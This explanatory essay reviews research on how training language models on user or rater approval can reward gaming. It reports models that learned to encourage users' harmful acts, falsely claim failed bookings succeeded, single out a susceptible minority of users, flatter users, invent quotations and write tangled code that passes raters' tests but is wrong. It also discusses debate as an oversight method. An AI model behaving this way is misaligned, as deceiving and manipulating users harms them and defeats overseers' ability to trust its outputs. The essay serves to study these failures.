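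Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether the association depended on people's initial opinions, which could have revealed opinions strengthening on both sides. They found no sign of this. But only about 40 conversations were free of sycophancy, and the researchers didn't assign it at random. The result fits the idea that agreement wins approval without changing opinions, but it can't rule out an effect as large as the one Rathje and colleagues found.

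### What "without changing beliefs" can still mean

The objection can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad reading is that when an assistant wins approval by agreeing with users, their beliefs don't change at all. That is sometimes true, most plausibly when a chatbot offers validation and no new facts, but it isn't safe to assume. The amateur poet who is told that a poem is wonderful may give it the same score as before, yet become more confident that it is ready to send to a publisher.

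The objection depends only on the narrow claim that a chatbot can win approval without moving anyone towards a view they didn't already hold, and that claim still holds. An assistant that always takes the user's side could score zero in a persuasion experiment, yet get better ratings than a more reliable assistant and leave many of its users more confident in their mistakes.

The experiments also suggest that winning approval and changing minds draw only partly on the same skill. Providing information seems to help with both, while validating people helps mainly with approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models were less persuasive when instructed to validate people. How well persuasion scores predict gaming therefore depends on whether a model trained on ratings learns to inform people or to validate them.

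## Models trained on user ratings

Researchers have trained models on ratings from simulated and real users to see what the models learn. In April 2025, OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. They trained it in rounds:

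1. The model talked to invented users, whose opening messages Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, and started the next round.

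They did this in four settings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Did it have to change the user's mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Encourage the drinking, theft or violence that the user already wanted to engage in | No |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user's politics, however extreme | No |
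| Booking a ticket | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of booking | Yes, about the booking |
| Advice on a risky act | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge an undecided user towards it | Yes, about what to do |

So the model could game approval without persuading anyone, as the objection claims, but in two settings it also learned to mislead or persuade. Lying about the booking took little skill because the user couldn't see the error message. The advice setting is closer to a persuasion experiment, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Simulated users there who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

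The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This gives the inference some support, because persuasion is one way to win approval and training may favour it more when developers block easier ways.

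None of this shows how real people's beliefs would change. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the user would take the risky step, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether they did. The results therefore depend on a language model's estimates of how people react. Real users might see through the chatbot's advice, or be easier to lead than the simulated ones.

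### A susceptible minority

Most people would probably not give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encouraged their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore varied the share of simulated users who would. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to encourage those users' addictions and give everyone else sensible advice.

The model distinguished susceptible users from the others using notes on each user's character, which described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. In another version, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that too. It did less well when both groups sent the same opening message and it had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

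After training with the 2% minority, the model scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. A persuasion experiment could also easily miss a change that affects few people, because it reports an average. If training made a model 30 points more persuasive with 2% of people and no more persuasive with the rest (invented numbers), its average score would rise by only 0.6 points.

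There is some evidence that real users reward harmful conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and those involving distorted beliefs made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average.

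That comparison is observational, so the subject of the conversation or the kind of person who leaves feedback may explain the result. Sharma and colleagues also found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot validated, and then acted on them. In those cases, the validation may have changed users' beliefs as well as won their approval.

Paid raters are probably harder to target than users. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

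### Hearts from real users

Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model on a mix of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on hearts in each version. They randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages.

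| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed only gibberish or "ok". This is clearly gaming, since the unnecessary goodbyes didn't help the user.

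But the goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, the extra goodbyes would have increased hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the model's more cheerful tone, and it is harder to say whether those hearts were undeserved. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual company, where cheerfulness may be part of what people want.

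The fall in helpfulness doesn't settle this either, because the score came from another reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices. Users' approval rose while annotators' predicted approval fell, and nobody checked the answers against known facts. Still, Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual responses, so training on it would do little to protect accuracy.

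The length of the model's replies changed by only 2%, but the most persuasive chatbots in the persuasion experiments wrote long answers full of factual claims. Users seem to have approved of the model trained on ratings mainly because of its manner, though the researchers who studied it didn't measure opinions or count claims.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

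OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

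The pre-release tests mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions.

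Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report warning signs in March, when OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails about users' extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary of the same investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

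Two days after the full release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

This is the best-known case of user approval rising when the model's behaviour didn't merit it. OpenAI rewarded approval in training, measured it in an A/B test, and later concluded that the model's behaviour was bad. But it published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much approval rose or whether answers became less accurate. OpenAI also didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

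Memory could have contributed to the sycophancy without any training on ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages that called for some disagreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. For GPT-4o, the description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement from about 28% to 46%. The users were invented and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

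### Whether a persuasion experiment would have predicted it

A persuasion experiment would probably not have given OpenAI a useful warning. The GPT-4o version from a month earlier was already more persuasive than its predecessor, but a model could make the same gain just by knowing more and writing longer answers.

Persuasion experiments also assign models a position to argue, which suppresses the withdrawn model's main fault, siding with the user. If it had still tended to agree with users despite those instructions, it might have conceded points and scored lower than before.

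A more direct test is to ask a model the same question several times, changing what the user claims to believe, and check whether the answer changes too. This doesn't require participants or measurements of opinion. It would not catch everything, since the model that targeted 2% of simulated users passed such tests, but GPT-4o's sycophancy was much less selective.

Developers can also predict approval without using persuasion as a proxy. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's predictions and the number of hearts users had given ten earlier versions of the chatbot. OpenAI knew that users liked its update, but needed some other way to tell whether they were right to like it.

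Most of the behaviour that OpenAI described required no skill at changing minds. A model can agree with a user who is already angry, or praise an idea the user is already proud of, without persuading them of anything. Urging impulsive actions could be an exception if the user was undecided, but OpenAI did not report how often that happened. Agreement may also have made some users more confident in their views, as it did in several experiments on sycophantic assistants, but that would be a result of winning their approval and not necessarily how the model won it.

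These cases show that models can game training on approval, but not that they did so by being persuasive. None of the researchers measured a model's effect on real people's opinions before and after training it on ratings.

### What raters reward in public datasets

If people generally approve of flattery, datasets that record their choices between AI responses should show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three such datasets. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between answers from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

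An AI grader identified the claims in each user's messages and judged whether they were valid. It then rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged inappropriate agreement, such as failing to correct a claim that needed correcting. Each "gap" below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the percentage in which it was less validating. The second row gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement.

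| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in validation | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in validation, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap in validation, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters slightly preferred responses that validated the user, often when the user was right. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge valid claims, as they should be. When only one of two responses agreed inappropriately, raters chose that response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

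This is evidence against the broad claim that approval data teaches flattery because people reward agreement whether or not it is deserved. It is still consistent with a narrower claim, that certain raters do so on certain subjects. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured responses that validated invalid claims about morals and relationships, subjects much like the Reddit conflicts in the experiments on sycophantic advice. However, that result may come from a small sample. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a sample close to that minimum would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

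The real gaps could also be larger than measured, because random grading mistakes tend to hide a real preference. Two other AI graders agreed that raters preferred validation overall, but any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for only 71 to 78% of responses. The audit doesn't cover the thumbs-up data that OpenAI used.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset in which users are mostly right could reward agreement for good reasons, yet still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. They didn't train a model on these datasets, so this risk remains untested.

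The researchers trained a small Llama model with AI graders, whose instructions they wrote around 20 values, such as supportiveness, that they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. Models trained with graders instructed to reward these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models whose graders were instructed to reward the opposite. The difference is small, but it means that a model's sycophancy does not necessarily come from human approval.

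### How a small preference grows

A slight preference among raters can still have a large effect, because training applies it repeatedly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version of RLHF that raises reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the simplest case, where every response that agrees with a user's mistake scores *d* higher than every response that corrects it, their result reduces to:

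odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(βd)

Here β is the strength of the training, and a 58% preference corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes 10% of the time before training. That rises to 13% with β at 1, 33% with β at 5, and 69% with β at 10. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why a modest gap in the data is not very reassuring.

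By the same formula, optimization reduces sycophancy when raters prefer correction. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, and found that agreement scored higher on average for about 30 to 40% of them. They also generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. So optimization doesn't always increase sycophancy, although one model was more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

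They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person will prefer answers that repeat their own mistake. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits that idea. But the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

In this analysis, the raters' preferences stay fixed, and training makes the model produce more of what they already tended to choose. A bias towards agreement is therefore enough to produce flattery, without the model changing anyone's mind. If raters preferred persuasive answers, training would make those more common too.

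## Raters convinced that wrong answers are right

When raters judge whether an answer is correct, approving it means believing it, so approval and persuasion are hard to separate. Flattery is different, because a rater can enjoy it without believing anything new. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, on tasks where the researchers knew which answers were right. Their results look like strong support for the inference, but other researchers have since found serious faults in how the models were trained.

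### Before and after RLHF

One task was the question answering described in the first section, in which raters had three minutes to check a model's argument against a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and take about 15 minutes to read. The wrong option was the most tempting one available. The raters were 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

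The other task used difficult programming problems. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained small models on three rewards. For the questions, they used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, and this rule matched their verdicts almost as well as the raters' verdicts matched one another.

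| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Share of raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judged right, and the researchers calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

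That column also suggests that training did not simply make raters more generous. About half of the answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would by itself have added about 12 points to approval, but approval rose by only 6. If the questions used for the false positive rate were typical, raters approved a smaller share of the right answers than before.

Raters put in as much time after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Depending on the experiment, between 71 and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

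Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### How the trained models fooled people

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. The inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before training, but afterwards they were good enough to convince raters. In one example, the model supported a wrong answer about academic journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

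The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, the arguments defended the same answer throughout, contained subtler errors about cause and effect, and used real lines from the passage that seemed to support the answer.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater tried. After training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests but failed most of the official ones. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, but the rater caught the mistake in the original model's program because its code was easier to follow. The trained model's code was more tangled, so raters had to rely on their tests, and it contained fewer of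 the common mistakes that raters looked for first.

The invented statistics resemble the inaccurate claims that persuasive chatbots made in policy conversations and that participants rarely noticed. The programs, however, contain no argument, and raters believed that a program worked because it passed their tests. A persuasion experiment would reveal little about a model's ability to mislead raters this way, yet approval rose most for the programs.

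Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads the model's internal activity. This kind of detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's programs.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the original code. They reproduced the basic pattern for the questions: the reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers' model already answered B 88.5% of the time before RLHF.

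They traced this to several faults:

- The reward model never saw the passage. It saw only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, so it could judge how convincing the argument sounded but not whether it was true.
- The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
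- The code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

For the first two reasons, the question-answering model could hardly learn to give correct answers, and the reward model couldn't have reliably rewarded them anyway. The question-answering model could therefore learn little besides how to sound right.

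Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the question-answering experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the scores no longer rose while accuracy fell. They blame the original effect entirely on the missing text, but this result doesn't quite support that, because the effect disappeared even though the text was still missing. The result supports their other conclusion, that the original result was fragile.

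Their definition of gaming is also stricter than it needs to be. If the reward model's scores rose while accuracy stayed near chance, the model was still gaming the reward model, even though accuracy didn't fall.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, the experiments with the task-specific reward model, or those with programs. They argue that a model has to game the reward model before it can game people, so one that doesn't game the reward model probably won't game people. That seems reasonable for the experiment they corrected. They expect the same problem with the task-specific reward model, which also lacked the passage.

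Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in real products trained on user feedback. Carroll also co-wrote the study in which a model learned from simulated users' ratings to lie about ticket bookings. But Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen and colleagues showed how often, or how strongly, ordinary training on annotators' judgements has this effect.

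According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that the reward model's flaws were part of the design, because real raters are short of time and information and a realistic reward model should reflect that. The lead author also cited a precedent, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which the human judges couldn't see the passage either.

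The reply has some merit, because many real raters do judge answers they can't fully check. But Wen and colleagues described their training as standard practice and did not discuss these limits as a deliberate choice. The precedent isn't very close either. Judges in the earlier study had software that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, while the model in the later study was free to invent them. The reward model was also supposed to stand in for raters who had the passage, even if they had little time to read it.

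### What the study still supports

The faults affected the training but not the human ratings, and people who had the passage in front of them did approve more wrong answers afterwards. The model learned arguments that persuaded people, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone. It could instead have learned nonsense that no human would accept, because it was trained against a reward model that could not see the evidence.

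The study is good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people if the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is poor evidence about how often developers train models under those conditions. A competent developer would give the reward model the passage. For a long legal analysis or a forecast, however, there may be no short text to check the answer against, and the reward model may then have nearly as little information as the one Wen and colleagues used.

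The corrected experiment is also evidence against the broadest form of the inference. The reward came from a model trained on ordinary people's votes, and training on that reward raised accuracy by 23 points once the reward model's input included what the answers were about. Approval-based training can therefore make a model more accurate when the truth is easy enough to check.

The programming result is probably the most reliable of the three because its faults were milder, though no one seems to have rerun the experiment with them fixed. However, the training rewarded passing two easy tests and used no human approval. The lesson is therefore as much about checkable rewards as about raters, because a program that passes a weak automatic check may also satisfy a person who checks it the same way.

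### One adviser or two opponents

Khan and colleagues used similar reading questions but reached a much more hopeful result. Only the models, not the judges, could read the story. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one of two answers, and half the time that answer was wrong. In others, two copies of a model argued for different answers over three rounds of debate. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the researchers limited the total length to 900 words in both formats.

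| What the human judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% |
| One adviser | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive without telling them which answer was right. A model wrote as many as 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win the judge's vote. "Persuasiveness" here means how often the judge sides with the model, so it also measures approval.

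Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive. Their experiment with human judges compared debate with advice but did not vary the models' persuasiveness in the same way.

In the following invented example, a single adviser becomes more persuasive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is right | 80% | 90% |
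| Judge accepts the adviser's answer when it is wrong | 40% | 60% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 75% |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 65% |

Khan and colleagues found that advisers gained more from persuasion when they were wrong than when they were right, which is why approval goes up while accuracy goes down. They suggest that the models could already argue well for right answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

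In the example, being right raised the adviser's chance of approval by 40 percentage points before the change, but by only 30 afterwards. As wrong answers become more convincing, a model trained on approval gains less from being right.

In a debate, however, every argument meets an opponent of equal skill. Khan and colleagues model this with the Elo formula from chess:

P(judge picks the right answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400))

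A debater has one strength rating for arguing for the right answer and another for arguing for the wrong one. The judge's accuracy depends on the gap between them, so it stays the same if both ratings increase by 200 points, but rises from 57% to 70% if the gap in favour of the right answer grows from 50 points to 150. Khan and colleagues found that the gap did grow as the models became more persuasive, presumably because a skilled opponent can find the line in the story that refutes a false claim.

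RLHF is closer to the single-adviser setup, because the two responses that a rater sees don't rebut each other. But real assistants choose their own answers and are often right much more than half the time, so raters would make fewer mistakes overall than judges whose adviser is assigned a side at random. Raters could still be just as bad at catching the wrong answers.

The good result for debate also depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. Their models had also already had RLHF, which may have made them better at defending true answers than false ones. It isn't clear that debate would work as well with models inclined to deceive. The researchers also only selected persuasive arguments and did not train the debaters to win.

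### Later experiments with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 that scientists had checked against published research. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. GPT-4o either debated a copy of itself or acted as a single adviser, and could cite real sources in both cases. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with a single adviser.

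The small average change with an adviser hides large changes in both directions:

| | Adviser argued for the truth | Adviser argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Judge began with the right answer | 89.6% ended right | 49.3% ended right |
| Judge began with the wrong answer | 74.7% ended right | 18.9% ended right |

When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, about half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it. Some of this is noise, since about 10% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it even when the adviser agreed with them. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong.

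That 63% is a false positive rate, close to the 65% and 70% that Wen and colleagues measured after training. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a model doesn't need faulty training to make people accept wrong answers this often. Rahman and colleagues told an ordinary model which side to argue. They did not train a model on approval, so their experiment doesn't show whether such training would lead a model to argue for falsehoods without being told to.

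*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a larger group of 507 people, divided among several formats. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed roughly the same with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

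These figures are less impressive than they look. People in the debate group started out below chance, so they might have improved somewhat just by guessing again. The final scores differ by 9 points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so the difference could easily be chance. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 88% in the earlier experiment with stories. Debaters in the newer study had no hidden text to quote from and no software to verify quotations, which may explain much of the gap.

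AI judges benefited less consistently. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters for training because AI graders now do much of the rating that humans used to do.

Debate can also be gamed. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which reinforcement learning through debate made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. They also cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced gaming compared with standard training on AI feedback. Having an opponent seems to help, but both sides can still exploit a consistent weakness in the judge.

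### Confident wording

Raters may also believe a wrong answer because of how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample.

The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

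Other crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. That doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores, because people may also describe a good answer as assertive. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusing to answer did. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward a confident wrong answer more than a refusal.

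Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. At the same quality rating, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model trained on preference scores by a different method. The two models differed in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern beyond English. In the contest between AI and champion debaters, however, the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human opponents and still persuaded more people. Perhaps confident wording matters more when someone is quickly checking an answer for errors than in a long conversation that offers plenty of other evidence. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

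### From policy opinions to checkable answers

A persuasion experiment about taxes or immigration gives a model one score, for how far it moves people towards its assigned side. When a question has a known answer, researchers need to measure both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones (the false positive rate). The difference between these rates determines how much a model gains from being right. Policy experiments can't measure either rate, because nobody can say which side was correct.

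There is still reason to expect some of the skill to carry over. Raters who can't check an answer in the time available have to judge a question with a known answer much as they would a contested one, by how many facts the argument contains, whether it is coherent and how well it fits what they already think. The COVID-19 claims were both politically contested and checkable, and a single adviser led many people to the wrong answer.

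Persuasive skill may work even better on checkable questions. Someone reading about an unfamiliar story has no opinion to defend, so a fairly weak argument can change their answer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the least confident judges changed 40.7% of their initially right answers to wrong ones after talking with a single adviser, compared with 26.7% for the most confident judges. Raters are often more like the least confident judges than like voters with settled views.

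Checking can make it much harder to convince raters that wrong answers are right. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments weakened its case for the theories much more than its case against them. Verified quotations probably gave the correct answer a similar advantage in the debates about stories. A policy persuasion score would therefore predict approval least well when raters can run the code, search the source or consult someone who knows the answer.

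A model can score higher by getting better at explaining right answers, so a higher score doesn't by itself mean that raters will make more mistakes, even when they have no way to check. Raters become less accurate only if the model improves more at defending wrong answers than right ones, as the single advisers did when Khan and colleagues made them more persuasive to AI judges.

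## A study that would decide the question

A persuasion score is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper. The outcome that matters here is how often people approve of wrong answers. Medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades, and some of their mistakes have killed people.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

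After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. Two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra heartbeats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

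Cholesterol is a less clear-cut case. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart disease. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomized trial found that it increased heart disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) suggests that the hormones cause harm in another way, perhaps by making blood clot more easily. A surrogate that works for one class of drug can fail for another.

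The same paper shows that even a perfect correlation is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every untreated patient's risk score equals their surrogate score, while every treated patient's risk score is 1.5 times their surrogate score. The correlation is perfect in both groups, but if the treatment lowers the average surrogate score from 50 to 40, the average risk score rises from 50 to 60.

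In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules this out. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate score, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. In the invented example, it improves the prediction a lot, because a surrogate score of 40 means a risk of 40 without treatment and 60 with it.

Few surrogates pass such a strict test. Researchers now often collect many randomized trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. According to Weir and Taylor's *Informed decision‐making* (2022), Germany's institute for evaluating treatments considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of this correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85. Regulators are often less demanding. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of American cancer-drug approvals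 based on surrogates, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and deaths.

### Persuasiveness as a surrogate

For language models, the "treatment" is a training run. Persuasiveness is a valid stand-in only if the training runs that make models more persuasive also make people approve of more of the models' wrong answers.

Prentice's criterion is stricter. It would require raters whose beliefs moved equally far to approve of wrong answers equally often, whatever the developer had rewarded in training. The experiments with agreeable assistants make this unlikely, because agreement can win approval without changing anyone's view. But belief change and approval of wrong answers could still be loosely related across training runs, which would be useful to developers.

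Weir and Taylor rank the evidence for surrogates from weakest to strongest: a plausible mechanism, a correlation among patients, and a set of randomized trials in which treatments changed both the surrogate and the outcome. As a surrogate, persuasiveness has a plausible mechanism and some correlations to support it. The experiment closest to the strongest kind of evidence made an AI persuader write short, slow replies, which lowered both its persuasiveness and its ratings. However, it changed the model's replies, not its training, and nobody rated answers that the researchers knew to be wrong.

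### Four versions of one model

A better study would start with a single open model that has learned to hold a conversation by imitating examples but has had no further training. The researchers would compare four versions of it:

1. One that they leave alone.
2. One that they train on approval, using people's ratings.
3. One that they train on attitude change, rewarding it for moving a rater's belief towards its answer.
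4. One that they train on correctness, using an answer key.

The three trained versions should differ only in what the training rewarded, so the researchers could use one set of responses for all three. Each rater would see a question, estimate the probability of each possible answer, read the model's response, estimate the probabilities again and rate the response. Every response would then have a rating, a measured change in the rater's beliefs and a mark for correctness from the answer key. The training runs should also use the same questions and algorithm, and move the model equally far from where it started.

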